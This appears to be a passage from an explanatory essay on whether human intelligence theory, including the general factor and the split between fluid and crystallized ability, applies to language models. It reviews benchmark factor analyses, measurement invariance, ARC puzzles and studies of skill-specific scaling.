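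As with Ruth and Karl, the same test can measure achievement in one system and intelligence in another, depending on what each was trained on, and developers often do not publish this. Novelty is also a matter of degree, and Gignac and Szodorai do not specify in their definition how novel a goal must be.

Their definition also differs from Chollet's by ignoring how much practice learning took. Mei and Oskar can both handle card-game situations that their practice did not include. If they do so equally well, the definition treats them as equally capable of achieving that novel goal, even though Oskar had three more rounds of practice.

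## Do language models show a general factor that splits into knowledge and reasoning?

People who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, whatever the content. Since 2023, researchers have looked for similar patterns in language models, using the statistics that Spearman introduced. They treat each model as a person and each benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, as a subtest. They then correlate the benchmarks across models and look for factors behind the correlations. If Cattell's theory carried over, benchmarks that depend on stored knowledge would form one group beneath the general factor, and those that depend on reasoning would form another.

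Studies usually report how much of the variance the largest dimension explains, but they calculate it in two ways. Suppose K benchmarks all correlate r with one another. A general factor then explains a share r of the variance, because each benchmark's squared loading is r. Other studies use the first principal component, a weighted sum of the scores chosen to vary as much as possible between models. It explains

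(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If five benchmarks all correlate 0.5 with each other, a single common factor explains 50% of the variance in scores, while the first principal component explains 60%. The component explains more because it also includes variation specific to individual benchmarks, so it would still explain 20% if the five benchmarks were uncorrelated.

### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks, ranging from summarising news articles to solving arithmetic problems. Most of the tasks correlated positively with one another, and the average correlation was 0.56. The researchers settled on three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). A test of factual knowledge loaded 0.82 on the comprehension factor, which correlated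 0.51 with the reasoning factor. At first sight, comprehension and reasoning look rather like crystallized and fluid intelligence.

The reasoning factor is harder to interpret than its name suggests. The task with the highest loading was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and which Burnell and colleagues had classed as a knowledge task. A test of spotting toxic comments also loaded strongly. The reason may be that two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on this factor, while no other model scored much above 1. They account for nearly four-fifths of the factor's variance, so it mostly separates them from the other 27 models. It could reflect anything OpenAI did differently with them, including training them to follow instructions. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, produced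 much the same three groups, but it used the same 29 models.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant dimension in a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They removed near-duplicates from 3,862 publicly listed models, leaving 591. They chose three tests for each of four broad abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, knowledge of particular subjects, and reading and writing. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73.

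The planned hierarchy, with four broad abilities under a general factor, failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. In the model that did fit, every test loaded directly on a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance. The average loading on this factor was 0.81. The knowledge and reading tests also shared a second, weaker factor, on which their loadings averaged 0.50. No separate fluid factor appeared. A set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96.

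The average correlation in people is only about 0.45 to 0.50. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac estimate that subtests given to people have a reliability of about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting both averages for measurement error gives roughly 0.75 for models and 0.6 for people, so the difference in reliability explains nearly half of the gap. The models' battery was also narrower. For example, it had no spatial tests.

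### Were the "fluid" tests fluid?

In people, fluid intelligence is often so close to g that no separate fluid factor is left over. We can conclude the same about language models only if the three fluid tests measured fluid reasoning.

The first was HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. The right answer is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. Choosing it takes some inference, but mostly familiarity with dogs and baths. Burnell and colleagues had classed HellaSwag as a knowledge task, and in their data it loaded 0.88 on comprehension and −0.04 on reasoning.

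The second test, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic problems. In one, a family has 180 children, with 5 boys for every 7 girls, and the boys share $3,900 equally. The solver has to work out that there are 75 boys, so each gets $52. This takes several steps, but schools teach all of them. The third test used elementary mathematics questions from the same exam collection as the tests of quantitative knowledge. One of these questions, about removing 98% of the contaminants from a tank, is a standard exercise in exponential decay.

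If the three tests measured one ability, they should correlate more with each other than with tests of something else. Ilić and Gignac published the correlations:

| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Elementary maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag ("fluid") | | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K ("fluid") | 0.58 | | 0.62 |
| Elementary maths ("fluid") | 0.45 | 0.62 | |
| Winogrande (reading) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Health (knowledge) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
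| Algebra and statistics (quantitative knowledge) | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

HellaSwag groups with reading, and the other two group with mathematical knowledge. Ilić and Gignac call their fluid tests acceptable at best and note that none used matrices. Their data are good evidence for a general factor and for some extra overlap between knowledge and reading. But we can conclude very little from the missing fluid factor, because no test in the battery could have revealed one.

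### Newer models and other batteries

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten harder benchmarks. A comparison with random data supported only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam. Competition mathematics loaded at 0.87, and two programming tests loaded above 0.9.

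This is strong evidence that the benchmarks developers usually report rank models in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that knowledge and reasoning are inseparable in models, because many of these benchmarks require both. Answering a graduate chemistry question, for example, requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to combine them. A psychologist could not separate Gc from Gf either if every test item combined a vocabulary question with a matrix problem.

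The same researchers also gave ten models a matrix test with pictures. Scores on it correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. For the six models with published results on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, the correlation with the matrix test was 0.87. This is weak evidence for the missing fluid factor because it depends heavily on one model, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 while the other five scored between 5% and 10%. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.65. The models also did better on matrices made of text than on pictures, so differences in their picture scores may largely reflect how well the models process images.

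Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including one for graduate-level reasoning and another for questions in specialist domains. This contradicts the single-factor result less than it seems to, because they kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variance and required the factors to be uncorrelated. That requirement prevents a general factor from appearing above the others, so the eight factors divide up whatever all the tasks share. They acknowledge that eight is not the only correct number.

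In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance, and the second was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. The second component therefore followed one company's priorities and did not separate knowledge from reasoning.

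### Does the general factor weaken when reasoning models arrive?

Most of these studies treat models from different years as one population. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined how the pattern changed over time, using 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the scores were available, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five of the following:

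- MMLU, exam questions on many subjects
- GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions

The first component explained 90% of the variance. Much of that could reflect progress, because pooling old and new models can create a correlation that neither group has. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 on one benchmark and 30 and 20 on another, while two new models score 80 and 90 on the first and 90 and 80 on the second. Within each pair, the model that scores higher on one benchmark scores lower on the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is 0.95.

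Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date and analysed how far each model was above or below that trend. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. So a general dimension remains after allowing for steady progress. But the correction does not remove every difference in scale, since companies release small and large models in the same month.

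To see whether the general dimension had weakened, Krakauer then analysed each period separately, leaving out GPQA:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which spend extra computation working on a question before they answer, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then appeared, separating "depth of search", where these models excel, from "breadth of recall". This would be the closest thing yet to a split between fluid and crystallized intelligence.

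The evidence for it is very weak, because the 64% comes from four models. Krakauer checked the larger samples by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled scores still reached 64% about one time in twenty. It would do so more often with four models, so the last row of the table cannot establish a general factor, let alone a second one. Krakauer says that the check cannot be applied to four models and calls the split a descriptive observation. In the seven analyses where it was possible, the first component always passed and the second never did. The four benchmarks also exclude GPQA, so MATH is the only test on the search side.

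The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has somewhat better support. It also appears when GPQA is included, from 92% to 77%, though with only seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes it to companies building more specialised systems. Another possible cause is that scores were approaching the maximum. The models' average on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences are small and noisy, which lowers correlations even if the models haven't become more specialised.

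When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated after each, the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. This is consistent with the decline, because the old, weak models stay in the sample and keep the correlations high, as in the example with four models.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and correlated the remainders. MATH then correlated 0.59 with GPQA, and GSM8K correlated 0.53 with HumanEval, but most other pairs had negative correlations. Krakauer takes the negative correlations as a sign that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, but much of this pattern would result from removing the component anyway. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from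 its five scores. Each model's remainders then add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

The two positive pairs are more informative, but they do not divide knowledge from reasoning. GSM8K and MATH both require mathematical reasoning but are in different pairs, and MMLU, the most knowledge-based of the five, is in neither. Difficulty may explain the pairs better. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier, so they mostly separate weak models from middling ones, while MATH and GPQA mostly separate middling models from strong ones. Benchmarks of similar difficulty would then pair up even if all five measured a single ability.

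### Other explanations of a general factor in models

The positive correlations between benchmarks are among the best-established findings in this field. Their causes are much less clear, and some of the likely ones have no close counterpart in people.

One is size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for how large the models are. If two benchmarks each correlate 0.8 with size and share nothing else, they will correlate 0.64 with each other, and a factor analysis will report a general ability with loadings of 0.8. Using 4,395 models and 19 kinds of reasoning and language task, Kearns fitted a model in which each ability depends on size:

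ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network that store what it learned in training. The term w is how strongly the ability depends on them. This model fitted better than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. Its estimates of the remaining abilities also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than a rival method did.

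That is good evidence that the factor tracks size, but the factor could still be real, because size may be what gives a model a general ability. Correcting athletes' results for lung capacity would similarly weaken the evidence of general fitness, even though lung capacity is part of being fit. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlated 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounts for less than a third of the factor's variance. But the number of parameters is only one aspect of scale. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) links mathematical skill more closely to the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning more closely to model size. Developers who increase data and size together will therefore raise both skills.

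Developers also train models on much the same text from the internet. The result could resemble Thomson's pool of small abilities. A model that trains on more of this text, or retains more of it, picks up thousands of separate facts and techniques, and any benchmark draws on some of them. Thomson treated the small abilities as unrelated, but larger training runs add many of them at once, so benchmarks should correlate even more strongly than he calculated.

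Many models are also closely related, because developers often train an existing model a little more and release it under a new name. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and equal numbers of parameters, and they got similar results from two larger samples that included more related models. But models with different names can still share an ancestor. A study of 591 people from a few dozen families would contain much less information than one of 591 strangers, and one unusual family could produce a factor of its own, as the two InstructGPT models may have done.

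The sample probably also combined two very different groups of models. Scores on the two history tests had standard deviations of 29 and 31 points, which is hard to get unless many models score near the 25% expected from guessing and many others score very high. The two tests correlated at 0.97, but that may mainly reflect the gap between models that can handle exam questions and models that can't, and it gives little information about differences among the capable ones.

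Selective release could instead lower the correlations between test scores among public models. Kearns notes that companies may publish only the models that do well in internal tests. If a company requires a high total score, it will release a model that is weak in mathematics only if that model is strong in other areas.

A general factor could appear because developers deliberately improve many skills at once, and this is the explanation that matters most for separating breadth from transfer. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each skill needs its own work, but customers want them all and developers pay to improve them all. Schools can show the same pattern as the contingent world. A rich school can hire better teachers of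 both French and chemistry, so results in the two subjects will correlate across schools. The general factor in those results would be the schools' budgets, since learning French does not improve anyone's chemistry.

Benchmark scores would look roughly the same whether models have a deep general ability or developers simply work on every category of task. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Either explanation could account for the correlation across categories being nearly as high as the correlation within them. The Claude models are slight evidence that it depends on what developers work on, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and the models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics.

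A task that no developer had prepared for would distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. In the deep world, a model's general score should predict how well it does on that task, whereas in the contingent world the score would summarise breadth and predict little about transfer. Epoch AI proposes testing this with an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data. But outsiders do not know what the models trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for those models.

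## Does a human test measure the same ability when a machine takes it?

Comparing a model's score with a person's makes sense only if the test measures the same thing in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. An item satisfies it if two test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering correctly, whatever group they belong to.

A standard model of test items expresses that chance as

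P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, in standard deviations above or below the average. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker succeeds half the time, and a measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Measurement invariance requires each item to have the same a and b in every group.

Suppose Ruth and Karl both have exactly average reasoning ability, so θ is 0. Karl has never seen a matrix problem, and a certain kind has a difficulty of 1 for people like him. Ruth has worked through thousands of them and knows the five types of rule, which lowers the difficulty to −1 for her. If a is 1, Karl has a 27% chance of solving each problem and Ruth has a 73% chance. On a test of 20 problems, he will get about 5 right and she will get about 15. A psychologist who doesn't know that she has practiced will apply Karl's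 difficulty to her and conclude that her θ is 2, which is 30 points too high on an IQ scale.

Psychologists can allow for practice by comparing a test-taker only with people who have practised as much, because the problems still separate better reasoners from worse ones within that group. For a language model, this would mean finding other models with the same training. No comparison group would help if the test-taker had memorised the answers, because they would get nearly everything right however badly they reasoned.

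The usual check for invariance compares people from two groups who have the same total score, to see whether any item is unexpectedly hard for one group. This check would not detect Ruth's practice, because it makes every matrix easier for her by the same amount. No item stands out, and her answers look exactly like those of an abler person. The psychologist needs to know what she practised or have other items that her practice did not affect.

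### A small program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, described about 960 lines of Perl code that scored close to the human average. The program identified the type of each question and then tried the rules that IQ tests commonly use for that type. A small change in a question's format could make the program fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, list some of the series it could continue:

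| Series | Rule | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 10, 13, 16 | Add 3 | 19 |
| 3, 6, 12, 24 | Double | 48 |
| 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 | Double and subtract 1 | 65 |
| 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 | Add the last two numbers, plus 2 | 32 |

The program also searched a list of 25,143 words for letters that finish one word and start another, such as "re" in "wi..nt", which gives *wire* and *rent*. It had no method for matrices, pictures or finding the odd one out. When it could not process a multiple-choice question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing, a quarter of a mark for a question with four options. They also retyped most of the questions into a form it could read.

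The program averaged 96 over twelve tests, with scores ranging from 59 to 112.5. It averaged about 106 on the eight tests from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 78 on the other four. A program that works by recognising certain question types will do best when a test-writer keeps reusing them, so the average of 96 depends a good deal on which tests were included.

The program did well on mathematics and logical reasoning, and badly on language and general knowledge. It could not handle any type of question that its programmers, Sanghi and Dowe, had not anticipated. They had done the fluid reasoning themselves when they studied a variety of IQ tests and worked out which rules kept coming up. But because continuing a series is a standard fluid item, a psychologist reading the scores in the usual way would have credited the program with decent fluid intelligence and very little crystallized intelligence.

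In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computer scientists to let him and his colleagues test their machines with a specially designed set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that IQ tests work for people because they can take for granted whatever nearly all people share. Nothing comparable holds for machines, which can behave in any way that someone can program. They also argued that a test's loading on g in people is a poor guide to what it shows about a machine:

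| Task | Relation to g in people | Machines in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Fairly weak | Good |
| Continuing a series | Very strong | Good |
| Reading distorted letters | Probably very weak | Poor |

If machines had lacked only general intelligence, they should have been worst at continuing series and should have had little trouble with the letters.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo added that factor loadings and item difficulties have to come from a population, and that machines do not form one. They thought the idea of an average machine was ridiculous, since someone can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. This objection is weaker now that there are thousands of language models with similar designs and training text, whose benchmark scores correlate positively. But loadings calculated from language models apply only to machines like them, so they would not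 have helped interpret the Perl program's score.

Detterman's colleagues could have beaten the program by choosing questions it could not answer. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared a battery of such questions to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out automated visitors. The battery would separate people from the machines of the day, but it would need replacing whenever the machines improved, and it would not necessarily measure intelligence.

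### Language models on the Wechsler scale

In 2024 Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave language models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Most models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people in verbal comprehension and at or above the 99.5th in working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns, the models that could process images scored between the 0.1st and the 10th percentile. This profile would be extremely unusual in a person, and a psychologist might well suspect brain damage.

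The working-memory result has a simpler explanation. In the usual digit-span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the test-taker repeats it from memory, sometimes backwards. A language model gets the digits as text, which remains available while it answers. This is like letting a person write the digits down, so we can learn very little from the score about the memory limit the test was designed to measure.

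The perceptual scores probably understate the models' reasoning. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, point out that conventional intelligence tests would have severely hindered Stephen Hawking, because he could communicate only slowly and in few ways. A model that misreads a picture has similar trouble with input, and will fail a matrix problem even if it could have found the rule from a description.

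Newer models are better with images, but Haznitrama and colleagues found a gap between text and picture matrices, which shows that the format still mattered in 2026. Researchers therefore need to test a model on the same rules in words or symbols before they can attribute a low score on a picture test to its reasoning.

### Is CHC theory incompatible with language models?

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that applying human cognitive frameworks to language models is a category error. Reddy gave models questions on four CHC abilities and scored 1,800 answers in two ways. Exact matching gave a mark only if the answer was identical to the expected one, while a language model acting as judge checked whether the answer contained the right idea. If the expected answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital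 of France is Paris", exact matching gives it 0 and the judge gives it 1.

| Ability | Exact match | Judge | Correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 42% | 59% | 0.69 |
| Crystallized knowledge | 100% | 37% | Undefined |
| Quantitative | 26% | 71% | 0.36 |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 50% | 0.33 |

Over all the answers, the two methods correlated only 0.175, which Reddy takes as evidence that human frameworks do not fit language models.

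The knowledge scores cannot be right, however. An answer identical to the expected one contains the right idea, so the judge should have accepted every exact match. The most likely cause is a faulty answer key or scoring script. (The abstract gives exact-match accuracy on knowledge as close to zero in one sentence and as 100% in the next.) The faulty scores also account for much of the main result. Reddy's published averages, spreads and correlations imply that the two methods would correlate at about 0.47 without the knowledge questions.

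Exact matching badly underrates models that answer in full sentences. Evaluators can fix this by marking answers for meaning, as examiners already do for definitions on the Wechsler vocabulary test. Reddy's IQ scores deserve little weight, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received an IQ of 121 and GPT-5 received 100, even though the judge rated GPT-5 higher on all four abilities.

Reddy also presents some conclusions as theorems without proving them. One states that the general factor in language models is a function of correlations in the training data, the architecture, sensitivity to prompts and how models split text into pieces, and that it has nothing in common with human g. These are plausible causes, but listing them in a function does not show that they are the right ones or the only ones. An "impossibility theorem" puts the probability that eight models would all get 50 questions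 right by chance at about 10⁻¹²⁰. The calculation assumes that the models guessed every answer with a 50% chance of being right, so it would give the same figure for eight people who knew all the answers.

### The ARC puzzles as a test of fluid ability

Chollet's ARC puzzles need no vocabulary and very few facts. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a blue shape moves down one cell and turns red. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private set of original puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

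Even here, the format makes a large difference. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, gave 100 of the puzzles to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It solved 19 when the grids were tables of numbers and at most one when they were pictures, though most people would find the pictures far easier.

Wu and colleagues then made puzzles that each used a single operation. GPT-4o solved 98% of the puzzles where a shape changed colour, but only 13% of those where a shape moved and 12% of those that required a mirror image. It solved 28% of the movement puzzles when the grids were smaller. In a separate comparison, it was right 24% of the time when the shape moved one cell up and 9% when it moved one cell diagonally.

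Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on something closer to crystallized intelligence and fail to grasp the operations. But a person who can see that a shape has moved up can also see that it has moved diagonally, and the size of the grid hardly matters. The pattern of errors suggests that GPT-4o had trouble tracking where cells were in a long string of numbers. If so, the puzzles were partly measuring how well GPT-4o could read a grid, a skill that can be taken for granted in people.

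The Tiny Recursive Model raises the opposite problem, because it did well on the puzzles but lacks nearly everything else people associate with intelligence. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described it in *Less is More*, which took first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. The model has about 7 million parameters. It starts with a rough answer and revises it many times, using a set of working numbers that it also updates. It solved about 45% of the original puzzles and 8% of those in the second version. Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, had solved 9% of the puzzles Wu and colleagues used, which came from the training set.

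The Tiny Recursive Model has learned no words or facts, and nobody could ask it to learn a card game or finish a number series. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a similar system that matched its score after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. Both systems train on the example pairs from the puzzles they are scored on, with the answers to the test questions hidden. According to Vakde, every concept needed for the scored puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

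These systems are in some ways what Chollet asked for, since they start with little knowledge and learn from a small number of puzzles. They are also good evidence that solving the puzzles does not require general knowledge. But we value a person's score on a fluid test mainly because it predicts how well they will handle other novel problems. That prediction rests on correlations found in people, and it fails for a system that can only transform grids. If a person and the Tiny Recursive Model both scored 45%, only the person's score would help predict performance outside the test.

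Small specialised systems have continued to improve. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 36% on the public leaderboard for the second version, and that the best competition entry reached 91% on the private leaderboard. The organisers are now preparing a fourth version. This resembles the cycle that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo predicted for batteries of machine-unfriendly tests, especially as *ARC Prize 2025* lists being hard for AI and easy for people as an important characteristic of the puzzles. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ARC puzzles are meant to measure reasoning, unlike distorted letters. Still, this year's machines may fail a puzzle for reasons unrelated to fluid ability.

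Scores on the third version, a set of small games without instructions, now depend heavily on how a model is allowed to keep its notes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% for both models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. People remember their earlier moves without special software, so the 99.9% score is arguably the fairer comparison with them. The best result under the standard set-up in December was 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Faisal, so the consultancy Forrester's post *AGI Has Arrived,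 But It's Just Barely Competent* is right to call the test solved only when models use their developers' memory features. ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra's result as real progress in generalization but does not claim that the model is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Measuring what a task demands

Theories of human intelligence can still help describe what tasks require, even if their factors do not carry over to machines. A removal job might require lifting 40 kilograms, reading an address and steering a van, whether a person or a robot does it. But the correlation between lifting and driving ability could differ between people and robots. CHC theory can supply a similar list of requirements, such as reasoning, memory and vision. Hendrycks and colleagues largely use it this way, and their ten separate scores do not require a general factor.

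A list of tasks does not give their difficulty. Psychologists estimate a task's difficulty from how many people succeed at it, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to calculate it from the task itself. Hernández-Orallo had tried this in 1998 with the C-test, which uses series of the kind found in IQ tests. The difficulty of a series was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it, and the test used difficulties from 7 to 14. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ test scores. But the Perl program then scored slightly better than people on the C-test and solved some of its more complex problems, a result that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe as fatal to their research plan.

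The calculation correctly measured how complicated a rule is, but that matters much less to a solver who already knows the rule. The same is true of Ruth's matrices. An item's demands depend on the item alone only if every solver starts with the same knowledge.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues, Hernández-Orallo among them, developed the approach much further in 2025, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and had a language model apply them to questions from 63 tasks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model gets these results on questions that demand reasoning and little else:

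| Reasoning demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 98% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 5% |

A model whose success rate on reasoning questions falls to 50% halfway between difficulty levels 3 and 4 has a reasoning ability of 3.5. This calculation doesn't compare the model with other models or with an average machine, which answers the objection that machines have no population. But the questions must require little besides reasoning, since a model might fail a hard chemistry question because it doesn't know enough chemistry.

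Repeating the process for every scale gives an ability profile. Zhou and colleagues used such ratings to predict which questions 15 language models would get right. Their predictions were better than those of methods that learned from the text of the questions, especially for tasks and benchmarks not used to fit the predictor. This is the best argument for the approach, since ratings unrelated to how the models solve problems should not predict their failures on new tasks.

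The objection that defeated the C-test still applies to the profile. If a developer trains a model on thousands of problems resembling those at level 4, the model may start solving 90% of them, and its measured ability will then rise above 4 even if its general reasoning has not improved. One of the scales helps by rating how unusual a question is, but a rater can judge only how common the question is in the world, and a developer may have trained the model on a private collection of very unusual questions.

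Researchers can also test what a score means by experimenting on a single machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recommends adapting methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was reacting to people's unconscious movements. One horse was enough for this test because Pfungst compared two conditions in which arithmetic and reading people's movements would lead to different results.

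In *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate many versions of the same grid puzzle, for instance by moving a shape anywhere from 1 to 30 cells. A model that had memorised one version should fail the others. Yang and colleagues also suggest that a model whose accuracy drops as the numbers grow may lack genuine fluid intelligence, but this is doubtful because people who understand multiplication also make more mistakes with longer numbers. Even a model that succeeds on every version may have learned that type of rule in training.

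Even abstract problems can be familiar to a model. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked 24 models to write and check proofs in symbolic logic, and argue that such problems require fluid intelligence because they have no real-world content. The test did reveal weaknesses that other tests had missed. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, consistently finished in the bottom half. But a model can learn symbolic logic from its training data, just as a student can learn it from a textbook.

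Their more useful result was that models often wrote proofs containing an invalid step, then rejected that step when they saw it by itself. A model's score for checking individual steps can therefore be a poor guide to whether it will avoid the same errors in its own proofs. People also make mistakes that they would notice in someone else's work.

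## Do knowledge and reasoning grow and break down differently in machines?

Researchers can run experiments on language models that nobody could run on people. They can train the same design at dozens of sizes, let a finished model work on a question ten times as long, or delete part of it and test what is left. Correlations between benchmarks could not settle whether knowledge and reasoning are separable in machines, but experiments like these might. If the two are really one ability, they should still rise and fall together when a researcher changes one thing at a time. (With people, too, ageing and brain damage gave better evidence on this than correlations did.)

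### How to spend a training budget

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

because each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is tiny by current standards, buys a model with 100 million parameters that trains on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters that trains on 5 billion. At a fixed budget, a model twice as large can read only half as much.

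Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether the best model size for a given compute budget is the same for knowledge as for reasoning. They used nine budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest, and trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At each budget, they tested models of different sizes on 19 datasets of factual questions and programming tasks, measured the probability each model gave to the correct answers, and fitted a curve to find the best size. They formed their hypotheses on one group of tests and checked them on another.

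Knowledge questions favoured more parameters than general text does, and code favoured more data. But about 58% of the training documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code, so a model might need more data to learn programming only because so little of that data is code. If a developer doubles the share of code, half as many tokens contain the same amount of code, and the compute saved can go into more parameters.

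Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the mix, raising the share of code from 11% to over 80% and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. For each skill, the best model size grew as its share of the mix rose. But at equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code, so the mix explains only part of the difference.

They could run this check only at the smallest budget, with models far smaller than those now in use. The choice may also matter less at larger budgets. The model size that best predicted web pages differed from the size that best predicted code by more than 30% at the smallest budget. At the three largest budgets the difference was smaller, though still above 10%.

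A bigger limitation is that the experiment uses code to measure reasoning. Roberts and colleagues chose code to avoid having to define reasoning, but programmers also have to remember commands and libraries. Their results hint that memory matters, because tests that covered many programming languages, including rare ones, favoured more parameters than tests in Python alone. This is probably because a model sees too little of a rare language to learn more than separate facts about it. The experiment is good evidence that different skills need different things from training, but it is unclear how far it applies to other kinds of reasoning.

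### Why facts take up space

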